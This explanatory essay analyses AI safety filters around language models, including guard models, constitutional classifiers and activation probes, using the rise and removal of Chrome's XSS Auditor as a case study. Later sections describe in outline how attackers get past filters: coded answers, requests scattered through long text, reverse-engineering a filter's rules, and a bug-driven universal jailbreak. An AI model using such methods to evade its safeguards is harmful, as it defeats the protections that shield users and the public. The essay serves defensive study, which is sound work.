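# When AI safety filters add risk: lessons from the browser XSS Auditor

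## What a safety filter is and how it can add risk

A safety filter is a program outside a language model that inspects the requests going in, the answers coming out or the actions the model is about to take, and can block or change them. Companies that offer language models to the public run these filters because training alone does not reliably stop a model from helping with, for example, weapons or malicious software. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen live traffic. Microsoft and Amazon supply filters with the models they host for business customers.

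From 2010 to 2019, Google's Chrome browser included a similar filter for web pages, the XSS Auditor. Google removed it because attackers easily got around it and because it blocked legitimate pages and leaked information. A filter that attackers can get around may simply be useless, but leaking information leaves its users worse off than having no filter at all. A filter around a language model can in principle also leave users worse off in this way.

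### The path of a request

Suppose a nurse uploads a hospital leaflet on poisonous plants to a chatbot and asks for a summary. The request usually goes through an input filter first. Amazon Web Services says its filter checks the input against every policy the customer has configured, in parallel to save time. If the input fails any check, the system discards the model's output and shows the user a preset message.

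The input filter often receives much more than the line the user typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the automated checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A paragraph in the leaflet may therefore set off a block even if the nurse's question is harmless.

If the prompt passes the input filter, the model starts to write, and an output filter examines the result. For the models Microsoft hosts, both the prompt and the completion pass through a set of classification models, according to its *Content filtering overview*. Some output filters run while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that updates its score with each new word fragment and stops the answer once the score is too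 high, which can leave the user with half a reply.

Providers differ in what they return to the user after a block. Microsoft's hosted models return an error naming the category of content that triggered the filter. On its Fable models, Anthropic passes most blocked requests to a less capable model and shows the user a notice about the switch.

### Filters, trained refusals and access rules

A nurse who gets no summary cannot easily tell why. The filter may have blocked it, or the model itself may have refused, because developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. The model's refusal comes from its own parameters and would remain if the operator switched the filter off.

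Access rules are different again, because they depend on who is asking rather than what they ask. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology filters and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 safeguards lists classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Offline monitoring looks for misuse after the event, so it doesn't block requests when they are made.

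Most evaluations of filters count how often the whole system refuses, which mixes the filter's blocks with the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The filters they tested replace the model's answer with a fixed message, so the researchers counted exact copies of that message as blocks and attributed every other refusal to the model.

Zhang and colleagues ran one text filter in front of two openly available models, with 100 prompts in each condition. When the filter received the disguised requests that an attacker would send, it produced 41 to 45% of the refusals, and the model produced the rest. The filter's share was zero when the harmful request arrived in a form that a text filter does not receive. It rose to 99% when the evaluators gave the filter the plain request behind the disguise, which a filter in service would never have.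 A table of overall refusal rates would not show these differences. Zhang and colleagues note that the share measures only how refusals were split between the filter and the model, not how much harm was prevented.

### Blocklists, classifiers and guard models

The simplest filter is a keyword blocklist, a list of words or patterns to search for. It takes little computing power and its behaviour is easy to predict, but it would block the nurse's leaflet for containing "poison" and let through a dangerous request that avoids the listed words.

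Most current filters are classifiers, which are trained models that give a text a score or a label, such as harmful or harmless. Some are small, while others, called guard models, are language models trained to act as a safety filter for another model. A guard model receives the conversation and writes a verdict, typically a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) describes Meta's LlamaGuard as the early example, and Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba have since released their own.

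### The threshold

Someone has to set a threshold, the score at which the filter acts, before it can block anything. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes filters that sort violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and by default block anything at medium or above. If a customer sets the threshold to low, the filters also block low-severity content.

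A filter can err by letting harmful content through, which is called a miss or false negative, or by blocking harmless content, which is called a false alarm or false positive. Lowering the threshold trades misses for false alarms because the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five harmless ones score 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 gives no false alarms and one miss, the text at 0.4. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three harmful texts but also blocks the harmless ones at 0.6 and 0.5. No threshold sorts all eight texts correctly, because two of the harmless texts score higher than the harmful text at 0.4. With any set of texts, lowering the threshold can only add blocks, so it never increases misses or reduces false alarms.

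Operators therefore choose which error they would rather have. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) openly describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that its classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often.

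Another approach is to fix the rate of refusals in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold in several of their tests so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how much attackers could still get through. Fixing one error rate makes two filters comparable, because a filter can otherwise look good on either measure by neglecting the other. Among the ten guard models that Young tested with their default settings, LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones, while Qwen3Guard-8B passed 91.2% and caught 82.0%.

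Those two figures also show that the trade-off can change. A better classifier separates the scores more cleanly and can reduce both kinds of error at once. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no figure for misses, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better discrimination and how much from a more lenient boundary.

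An operator can also use two thresholds. In the design studied in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a classifier that needs very little compute settles the cases it scores clearly low or clearly high, and a stronger model that needs more compute examines those in between. Engineers call this a cascade.

### Why most blocks can be false alarms

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it flags something if what it looks for is rare. If ten out of one million exchanges are harmful, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will flag about 500 harmless exchanges.

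| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,490 | 999,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 999,491 | 1,000,000 |

About 500 of the 509 blocks, or 98%, are false alarms. Anyone reviewing the blocked exchanges would read about 56 false alarms for each real case.

The ten and the nine are invented for illustration, but the 0.05% comes from a real trial. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment (a trial in which a system processes real traffic without acting on it), and the classifiers flagged 0.05% of all queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, which is low. The earlier system of Sharma and colleagues added refusals on 0.38% of production traffic, which in the same example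 would mean about 3,800 false alarms for the same nine catches.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are, which outsiders rarely know. If a thousand of the million exchanges were harmful and the filter again caught nine in ten, it would make 900 correct blocks and the same 500 false alarms. Nearly two thirds of its blocks would be right, even though the filter was no better than before. The proportion of false alarms among blocks is therefore a poor measure of a filter's quality unless one also knows how much of the traffic is harmful.

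Lowering the threshold can catch more harmful exchanges, but it also interrupts more harmless ones. Suppose that catching the tenth harmful exchange meant doubling the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. The operator would interrupt another 500 harmless exchanges to stop one more harmful one. That may well be worthwhile if the harmful exchange is a request about building a biological weapon, especially if interrupted users only have to rephrase a question. It looks much worse if the block halts a long automated task, or if the tenth exchange was only rude.

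### Failing, and adding harm

NIST, the American standards institute, defines a system's attack surface as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. Every component that handles outside input adds to the attack surface, including a safety filter. The filter has to process text that attackers wrote, it can block content, and outsiders can often see how it reacts.

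A filter can fail without adding risk. It adds risk only if the system is less safe with the filter than without it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for requests that text-only filters do not receive. Against one model, the attacks worked 60% of the time with no filter, and 59% and 61% of the time with two text-only filters. The filters failed completely on these requests, but the system was about as safe as it had been without them. Such a failure wastes money and computing time, but the model would have given the harmful answer anyway.

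A filter can make a system less safe than it would be without one, for example by revealing information. Each block gives outsiders a clue about the filter's hidden rules, and *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that they can closely approximate a filter's policy from its decisions with modest resources. An error message that names the category that triggered the block helps honest customers, but it also gives everyone else more information about the rules.

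Filters also do harm by blocking what should run. Some of these false alarms are accidental, and others are caused by an attacker who plants text that trips the filter in a document somebody else will open. A filter can also block legitimate work when it breaks down. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter meant to keep coding assistants from sending out confidential data, blocks the prompt on any error of its own, including a network failure or a classifier that takes longer than ten seconds. The paper argues that a leak can't be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. That reasoning seems sound for preventing leaks, but it means that developers can't use the assistant while the filter is down.

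A third possibility is that the filter itself misbehaves, since guard models are language models and can fail in the same ways. Young found two that sometimes wrote a substantive reply to the harmful prompt instead of classifying: NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. These rates come from automatic detection of long, conversational outputs, with a sample checked by hand. The harm depends on the surrounding software. Software that accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" from the guard model would discard the reply, but software that passes the text along would give the system a second source of harmful answers that it didn't have before the filter was installed.

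Finally, a filter can add harm by leading its owners to drop better protection. They may neglect a model's safety training because the filter seems sufficient, or open a system to users who would otherwise not have had access. In these cases, "the same system minus the filter" is the wrong comparison, because without the filter the operator would have built or released something else. Anthropic writes that strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable 5 to all users, so a serious bypass would expose capabilities that the company otherwise reserves for organisations it has approved. Anthropic argues that this risk is acceptable because the filter is only one of several layers, and because waiting for a more precise biology filter would, by its own estimate, have delayed general access by weeks or months. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much protection the filter provides, which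 cannot be determined from an overall refusal rate.

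## How browsers adopted and removed the XSS Auditor

Browser makers spent more than ten years learning how much protection filters like the XSS Auditor provide and what problems they cause. These filters were meant to stop cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack that makes a trusted website run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser.

### Reflected XSS

Suppose a garden centre's website has a search box. When a visitor searches for "ferns", the word appears in the page's address, and the server copies it into the heading "Results for ferns". If the server copies the text unchanged, somebody can put a short script in the address in place of the search word, and the server will write that script into the page. The browser then runs the script because it came from the garden centre's server, like the rest of the page.

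A harmless script of this kind might open a small box containing the number 12345, but a malicious one can do anything the garden centre's own scripts can. David Ross's *IE8 Security Part IV* lists stealing the cookies that keep a visitor logged in, recording keystrokes and acting on the site in the visitor's name. The attacker only has to get the visitor to open the prepared link. Engineers call this reflected XSS because the server sends the script straight back to the browser that made the request.

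XSS has other forms. In stored XSS, the attacker saves a script on the site, for example in a comment, and the site sends it to later visitors. In DOM-based XSS, the mistake is in the page's own scripts, which run in the browser and insert untrusted text into the page.

The proper fix for the garden centre is to convert the characters that mark code, so that browsers display the search word as plain text whatever it contains. Each such flaw is easy to fix, but according to *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010), finding all of them on a large site is much harder, and many sites never do. By 2008, public websites listed tens of thousands of XSS flaws. A filter in the browser could protect visitors to vulnerable sites even if the owners hadn't fixed them.

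### The Internet Explorer 8 filter

Microsoft, where Ross was an engineer, announced such a filter for Internet Explorer 8 in July 2008. The filter relied on the same script appearing in both the request and the returned page during a reflected attack.

Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008) describes a two-stage check. The filter first scanned the request for patterns typical of script, using regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns. If nothing matched, the page loaded unchanged. For each match, the filter built a signature loose enough to allow for characters that a server might drop or change, then searched the returned page for it. If it found the signature, it replaced one character of the suspect code with a "#" so that the browser would not recognise it as code. The rest of the page appeared as usual, with a notice.

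The filter changed so little because Microsoft's top priority was not to disrupt working websites. Microsoft ruled out blocking whole pages or asking users questions they couldn't answer. The same priority limited what the filter would catch. Ross wrote that it was "not, and will never be, an XSS panacea", and the design did not cover, for example, text injected into the middle of one of the site's own scripts.

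Ross also required that the filter not create attacks that would not otherwise exist. This was a risk because the filter edited web pages based on text that an attacker could choose. Microsoft's engineers chose which characters to overwrite with that risk in mind, but researchers soon found pages that the edits made vulnerable. Eric Lawrence, who worked on the browser at Microsoft, later confirmed in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018), on his blog text/plain, that attackers had used the edits to introduce XSS into sites that were otherwise free of it.

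### Moving the filter behind the parser

Bates and colleagues studied the Internet Explorer filter and two Firefox filters, NoScript and noXSS. They found ways around all three and blamed a design decision the filters shared. A browser's HTML parser turns the text of a page into a tree of headings, links, scripts and so on, and a separate JavaScript engine then runs the scripts. The three filters examined the text before the parser did, so they had to predict which parts the parser would treat as script.

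These predictions cause both false alarms and missed attacks. When a page displays a script in an editable text box, the browser treats it as plain text, but the Internet Explorer filter flagged it as an attack. In other cases the browser decoded text differently from the filter, so an attack could go undetected. Imitating the browser's parser more closely reduces these errors but takes more processing time. The noXSS filter included its own full JavaScript parser and made pages load 14% more slowly.

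Bates and colleagues also showed how an attacker could turn a filter against a site that had no XSS flaw. The attacker copies text that always appears in the victim's page into the request's address. The filter finds the same text in the request and the page, and disables it in the page. A false alarm that an attacker causes on purpose is called an induced false alarm. The researchers used one to disable a Facebook style sheet that confined third-party "gadgets" to a small rectangle. A gadget could then draw a convincing fake login page on facebook.com. Google, YouTube and Blogger had already switched the Internet Explorer filter off for their pages and relied on their own defences.

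The new filter, the XSS Auditor, sat between the parser and the JavaScript engine. The browser had already identified the scripts by that point, so the filter didn't have to infer which parts of the page were scripts. It could also block a suspect script without editing the page, by not passing the script to the engine. Bates and colleagues measured no slowdown, and the attack on Facebook's style sheet did not work against the Auditor.

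The Auditor still had to compare each script with the request. It first decoded the request roughly as a server would, and it ignored certain characters that servers often add or alter. The comparison had a weakness that placing the Auditor elsewhere in the browser could not fix. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, the design page of the open-source project behind Chrome, gives the example of a page that always contains a script to display "12345". The Auditor reports nothing on an ordinary visit, but if the address contains the same script, it reports an attack because it cannot determine whether the server copied the script from the address or always included it.

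### The evidence in 2010

To estimate how many real flaws the Auditor would cover, Bates and colleagues randomly sampled 330 reports from xssed.com, a public collection of XSS flaws. They discarded 76 with dead links, 87 whose flaws the sites had since fixed and 22 that were not XSS. Of the remaining 145 live flaws, 96.5% were in scope, meaning the researchers had designed the filter to block every way of injecting a script through them.

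The 96.5% figure supports only the claim that most publicly reported reflected flaws were of a type that the design addressed. It is not a success rate, because the researchers classified the flaws by type and did not count how many attacks the filter stopped. They also noted that the sample favoured flaws that automated scanners could find, and that leaving out repaired flaws might have skewed it further. The sample contained no stored XSS.

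The researchers had already narrowed that design once to avoid false alarms. An early version broke Facebook's chat, which loaded a script from an address given in the request. Facebook's server checked that the address was one of its own, but the Auditor could not detect this. The researchers therefore stopped covering that type of flaw, which none of their 145 examples had. They found such problems by releasing the filter in test versions of the browsers and waiting for users to complain, a method that probably misses broken pages that nobody reports.

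Bates and colleagues had "low assurance" that their filter had no remaining misses, and they fully expected outsiders to find more. But they thought these would come from programming errors, which browser makers could fix through automatic updates. They recommended that every browser include a filter as a second line of defence and warned web developers not to make it their primary one.

Google turned the Auditor on by default in Chrome 4. Adam Barth, one of the three researchers, announced it as an experimental feature in the Chromium Blog post *Security in Depth* in January 2010. He acknowledged that Google already knew a few ways around it and asked readers to send in more. He thanked several people for their help, including the security researcher Eduardo Vela, who nine years later argued for removing the Auditor.

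### What got past it

The expectation that misses could be repaired did not hold up well. In a bug report titled *XSSAuditor should have fewer false negatives*, Barth (2011) wrote that the filter had very few false alarms but a number of misses, some of them in places that the design did not cover. The project eventually closed the report and chose not to fix the problem. The Chromium developers also decided to record bypasses as ordinary bugs rather than security bugs. That policy is sensible for a second line of defence, but it also suggests that outsiders should expect only limited protection from the filter.

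The largest published test of the Auditor appeared in 2014 in *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting*, by Stock, Lekies and colleagues. They collected 1,602 real vulnerabilities on 958 domains and built a program that used detailed knowledge of the Auditor to try to generate a bypass for each one. The program succeeded for 73% of the vulnerabilities and on 81% of the domains.

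All 1,602 flaws were DOM-based, but the Auditor's designers had meant it to stop only reflected XSS. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how often the filter failed at its intended job, and it doesn't contradict the 96.5% from 2010. Stock and colleagues suspected that some of the weaknesses would also apply to reflected attacks, but they left this for others to test. They chose the Auditor because it was the most advanced filter in wide use against DOM-based attacks.

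Stock and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded because they never went through the HTML parser, so the filter behind it never checked them. Other attacks went through the parser in fragments that a script added to the page. The Auditor had originally checked such fragments, but Google turned that check off because it slowed down some web applications. Even where the filter was active, the script in the page did not always match the text in the request, for instance because the site had altered that text or added its own. Stock and colleagues found 13 bypasses that exploited weaknesses in the matching, although many bug hunters had been studying the filter for years. They concluded that text comparison was inherently imprecise and that further repairs would not change this.

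They also built an alternative for DOM-based attacks, which marks every character that an outsider could have supplied and tracks it through the browser. If marked characters are about to become code, the browser blocks them. In a crawl of the 10,000 most visited websites, the rule for JavaScript blocked something on 50 sites, 22 of which had a real vulnerability at that point. The method works because the text's whole path lies inside the browser. In a reflected attack, the text passes through a server that the browser cannot inspect, so the Auditor could only compare the request with the response.

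Websites were meanwhile moving more of their work into scripts in the browser, where DOM-based flaws arise, and this favoured attackers. The security researcher Frederik Braun cites a 2017 study that found easy bypasses of the Auditor in 13 of 16 JavaScript frameworks, the ready-made libraries for building sites. Bug hunters joked that nobody was really a security researcher until they had found a bypass, according to ZDNet's *Google to remove Chrome's built-in XSS protection (XSS Auditor)*.

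Lawrence notes that attackers could also adjust an attack until it passed the filter before using it on anyone. Chrome released a new version about every six weeks and Internet Explorer much less often, so a known bypass could keep working for a long time.

### Removing a script or blocking the page

At first, Google had Chrome remove only the script that the Auditor flagged and display the rest of the page. This kept false alarms from blocking whole pages, but it also let outsiders disable individual scripts on pages they did not control. If one of those scripts performed a security check, the page would run without that check.

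Websites could override the Auditor's default behaviour by sending a short instruction with each page, either to block the whole page on a match or to turn the Auditor off. Google chose blocking for almost all of its applications, and Facebook turned the filter off. In *Intent to Ship* (October 2016), Google's Mike West proposed making whole-page blocking the default. He called the existing behaviour "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds", because developers who didn't know about the filter could not defend their sites against it. His colleague Artur Janc added that Google had suffered XSS attacks specific to Internet Explorer in a few places where its developers had forgotten to ask for blocking.

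The discussion produced some of the few published figures on how often the Auditor acted. In one week on a test version of Chrome, it removed scripts 2,617 times and blocked 16 whole pages. West put the removals at three or seven per million page views, depending on the method of counting. He could not say how many were real attacks. He did not remember any recent reports of false alarms, but Google had only just begun to collect basic statistics on the Auditor, more than six years after its launch. He also said that some members of Google's security team preferred to remove the Auditor altogether, which he opposed.

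Chrome 57 made blocking the default in March 2017, and false alarms became much more visible. Within weeks, Jussi Palo (2017), in *SharePoint Script Editor Web Part causing ERR_BLOCKED_BY_XSS_AUDITOR*, reported that Chrome was stopping people from working with Microsoft's SharePoint, a tool for building company websites. One of SharePoint's editing features sends script from the user's browser to the server and gets it back in the next page. The Auditor was built to detect this pattern, so any script would trigger the block. The Chromium Projects advised such sites to encode the script before sending it or to opt out of the filter.

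More seriously, whole-page blocking could reveal what was on a page. Browsers let one website display another inside a frame, but the same-origin policy stops the outer site from reading the inner one. A malicious outer site could put a guess about a script on the inner page into the address it requested. If the guess was right, the Auditor found a match and blocked the page. The outer site could sometimes detect the block without reading the page, and it could keep guessing. Security researchers call a system like this an oracle, because its yes-or-no reactions let an outsider learn something hidden.

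The attack worked only on pages that met certain conditions, but the inner page didn't need to have an XSS flaw, so the filter could expose a site that was otherwise secure. *CVE-2017-5045*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that the Auditor let a remote attacker work out the values of variables in a page's scripts. The entry covers versions before Chrome 57, when sites still had to ask for whole-page blocking. Google fixed this signal and most of the others it knew of, but new ones kept appearing. Braun describes one from November 2018, when Chrome reacted to its own error pages in a way the outer site could observe.

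Google then went back to removing single scripts. The change reached ordinary users in April 2019 with Chrome 74, and it brought back the old weakness. In a hacking contest, a researcher known as terjanq showed that he could disable a site's own XSS defence by making the Auditor remove a library the defence depended on. He told The Daily Swig (*Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security*) that the change had not closed all the leaks either. He thought the older behaviour was more dangerous, and recommended leaving the filter off unless a site asked for it.

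Both settings had drawbacks, though neither was simply a mistake. Removing a script changes how a page behaves, and blocking the page produces a signal that others may be able to detect. Google had a good reason to abandon the old default each time it switched, but not a very good reason to trust the new one.

### The removals

Microsoft was the first to abandon its filter, announcing in July 2018 that it was retiring it from Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer. It said that newer standards such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site declare which scripts may run, kept its customers protected. This somewhat overstated the protection, since such a standard protects a site's visitors only once the site adopts it, while the filter had been on by default.

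Lawrence gives a more mundane account of the decision. A rewrite of Edge's page-downloading code had accidentally reversed one of the filter's rules, so it skipped requests from other websites and checked requests from within the same site. While sorting through the many bug reports that followed, the team concluded that the filter's problems had long outweighed its benefits and removed it instead of repairing it. Lawrence also observed that even a perfect filter of this type could address only one of four classes of XSS. Firefox had never included such a filter.

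Google's security team had been pressing for the same step. Naked Security's *Google Chrome is ditching its XSS detection tool* quotes Eduardo Vela Nava, the researcher Barth had thanked in 2010, who was by then a senior security engineer at Google. He reported that over three months his colleagues had looked at every internal XSS bug that triggered the Auditor and found a bypass for each of them. He added that they had not found "any evidence the XSSAuditor stops any XSS".

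The survey is better evidence on reflected attacks than the 2014 study, because it started from bugs that the filter did detect. However, the quoted statement does not give the number of bugs, and the people looking for bypasses were among the best in the world at finding them. The filter might still have stopped an attacker who copied an old script from a public list, but someone trying to get into Google's applications is unlikely to be that careless, and people who could never have found a bypass themselves can reuse one that works.

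Vela Nava also complained that his team found it difficult to explain to developers why they should fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. A reader of Ross's announcement, writing as a security consultant, had predicted this in July 2008. He expected programmers to treat the filter as an excuse not to learn secure programming, and said it was already hard enough to convince them that a fix was necessary. Neither gave figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

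Chrome's security team rejected the proposal at first, according to Braun. But on 15 July 2019, Thomas Sepez (2019) announced in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that Chrome would remove the Auditor. He gave five one-line reasons: there were many ways to bypass the filter, it broke some legitimate sites, there was no good way to respond to a detection, it leaked information between sites, and fixing all the leaks had proved difficult.

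Only the first of these reasons is about attacks that the filter missed. The other four would have applied even if it had recognised every reflected script, and they seem to have strongly influenced the decision to remove it. West, who had argued against removal in 2016, now approved it because of the leaks, though he wrote that he wished the filter could have worked. Google disabled the Auditor on 5 August 2019 and deleted it from Chrome 78.

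WebKit, Safari's engine, kept the Auditor for two more years. Bates and colleagues had originally written it for WebKit. In *Intent to Remove*, Brent Fulgham (September 2021) called it "a great idea in its day" but said the work of maintaining it now far outweighed its small, "perhaps nonexistent" benefit. The WebKit developers removed it soon afterwards.

### The comparison as five premises

It is tempting to argue that filters around language models resemble the XSS Auditor and will end the same way. That argument combines several claims, and some of them could be true of a language-model filter while others are false. Bypasses alone would not have been a strong case for removing the Auditor, since a cheap filter that stops only careless attackers is still worth having. The case became strong because the filter also did damage and because websites had a better remedy. Applied to language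 models, the comparison needs these premises:

1. Filters are bypassable. People who study a filter can keep finding ways past it, and repairs do not catch up. A company that runs a filter on its own servers can at least change it without waiting for a browser release.

2. Filters are leaky. Their reactions tell outsiders something that should stay hidden. The Auditor could reveal the contents of another site's page. Learning the rules of a language-model filter may help an attacker, but it is a different kind of loss from having one's private data exposed.

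3. Filters are abusable. An attacker can set one off deliberately and harm somebody else. This requires a victim as well as an attacker, so it is a greater concern where a model reads documents and web pages written by strangers than where a user can only block his own requests.

4. Filters are misleading. People who build or buy a system trust the filter too much and neglect the weakness underneath. With the Auditor, the evidence for this was the experience of security engineers, and nobody had measured it.

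5. Filters are replaceable by something better. A website can remove an XSS flaw by treating a visitor's text strictly as text. For a language model to have an equivalent, its developers would need a similarly dependable way to keep it from giving harmful help or obeying instructions hidden in a document.

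## Denylists, learned classifiers and what they miss

The XSS Auditor was a denylist, a filter that allows everything except what it recognises as bad. It let a page run every script except those it matched to the request. An allowlist blocks everything except what it recognises as acceptable. People could keep finding ways past the Auditor partly because scripts ran by default, so anything that spoiled the match let them through.

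Denylists have a poor reputation in security because an attacker needs only one bad input that the defender failed to list. A trained classifier can recognise harmful requests that nobody listed in advance, so it isn't clear how much of this problem applies to classifiers.

### Whether a classifier is a denylist

A keyword blocklist is plainly a denylist, though an engineer can at least read the list and know what it will miss.

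A guard model is harder to classify as permitting or blocking by default. Its developers train it on examples of harmful and harmless text, and it then labels any text it receives. It can label a threat "unsafe" even if the wording is new, but it must also label text that resembles nothing in its training. If it usually labels such text "safe", it permits by default, as a keyword list does.

Thresholds push learned filters towards this default of passing unfamiliar text. A filter set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations has to pass the rest, including many about subjects its developers never considered, so it can't block text merely because the text is unfamiliar.

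Constitutional Classifiers, the system that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, is an interesting test of the definition because its rules list both acceptable and harmful content. The researchers wrote these rules, which they call a "constitution", in ordinary language. In their chemical-weapons example, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

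A language model without the usual safety training then wrote requests covering these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. To vary the examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased them and applied known bypass techniques. They also had a model generate new attacks. They added harmless text from outside contractors, then trained language models on the combined data to act as classifiers.

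The harmless rules supply examples from near the boundary, which teach the classifier to distinguish asking what bleach does from asking how to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues included them to limit false alarms. They are not an allowlist, which would block a question about Roman pottery unless somebody had approved the subject. In this system, that question matches neither set of rules and should pass.

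The cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5 comes closer to an allowlist, because a request has to "look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. Anthropic intends the filter to block everything in the first two categories. Because of its wide safety margin, the filter also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

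Even this filter allows requests by default if they fall outside cybersecurity. Anthropic lists several activities the filter does not cover, including cheating in games and fraud that involves no malware. Other classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. The strict standard therefore applies only to requests the filter recognises as being about cybersecurity, and an attacker who hid the subject well enough could avoid it.

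A learned classifier is best described as a denylist that generalises, which makes it an improvement on a list of words. In automated tests, the version of Constitutional Classifiers that Sharma and colleagues designed for everyday use refused over 95% of bypass attempts held out from its training, some of which used new techniques. The same model without classifiers refused 14%.

When a filter generalises, developers can't inspect it to see what it will miss. They have to test it, and a fixed set of attacks makes the filter look better than it is because real attackers change their approach after each block. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on artificial tests can produce a filter that does well on those tests and on little else.

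### When the filter and the model receive different things

A classifier can judge only what it receives, however well it generalises. The browser filters before the Auditor failed when they interpreted a page differently from the browser's parser. A language-model filter can have a similar mismatch with the model it guards if it receives less than the model does or processes the same material differently.

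Zhang and colleagues tested text filters that missed requests because the requests never reached them, so a better classifier would not have helped.

A subtler problem arises when the filter is less capable than the model it guards. Operators usually want a filter to cost much less than the model, so they choose a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it handles a language or encoding that its weaker monitor does not.

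This doesn't mean that better models are generally less secure. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to attack in a public competition, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The institute concluded that a system's protection depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into building and testing defences.

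Anthropic's main example of mismatch came from its first Constitutional Classifiers, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier did not receive the request, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to arrange a coded answer. If the input classifier missed such an attempt, the output classifier could miss the coded answer too.

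Cunningham and colleagues found attackers exploiting this gap. Neither classifier checked the whole exchange. Some harmful requests looked harmless when scattered through a long text, and some answers made sense only to someone who had also read the request.

The researchers applied two of these attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a much worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could design another that reduces accuracy less.

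Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking as the model writes. The existing input classifier did this well without special training. Using it this way took about 50% more compute than running the two separate classifiers, because a larger model now had to process the output.

An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together, but it can still be less capable than the model it guards. The researchers' later design partly avoids this by adding a linear probe, which uses the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

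The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion.

To train the probe, the researchers had one label for each whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer while it is still being written. A harmful and a harmless exchange may start with the same paragraph, and ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards the middle. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one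 odd word would not stop an answer.

The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work the researchers had kept out of the training data. That nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and their scores were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. This may be because a probe detects things a smaller model misses, but the researchers did not test that explanation directly. They also limited the exchanges in these tests to 20,000 tokens, so the results may not hold for very long documents.

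Ordinary programming errors can also defeat a filter. In the first bug bounty, one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a single bypass that works across most forbidden requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the software around the output classifier. The bug let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### What the testers found

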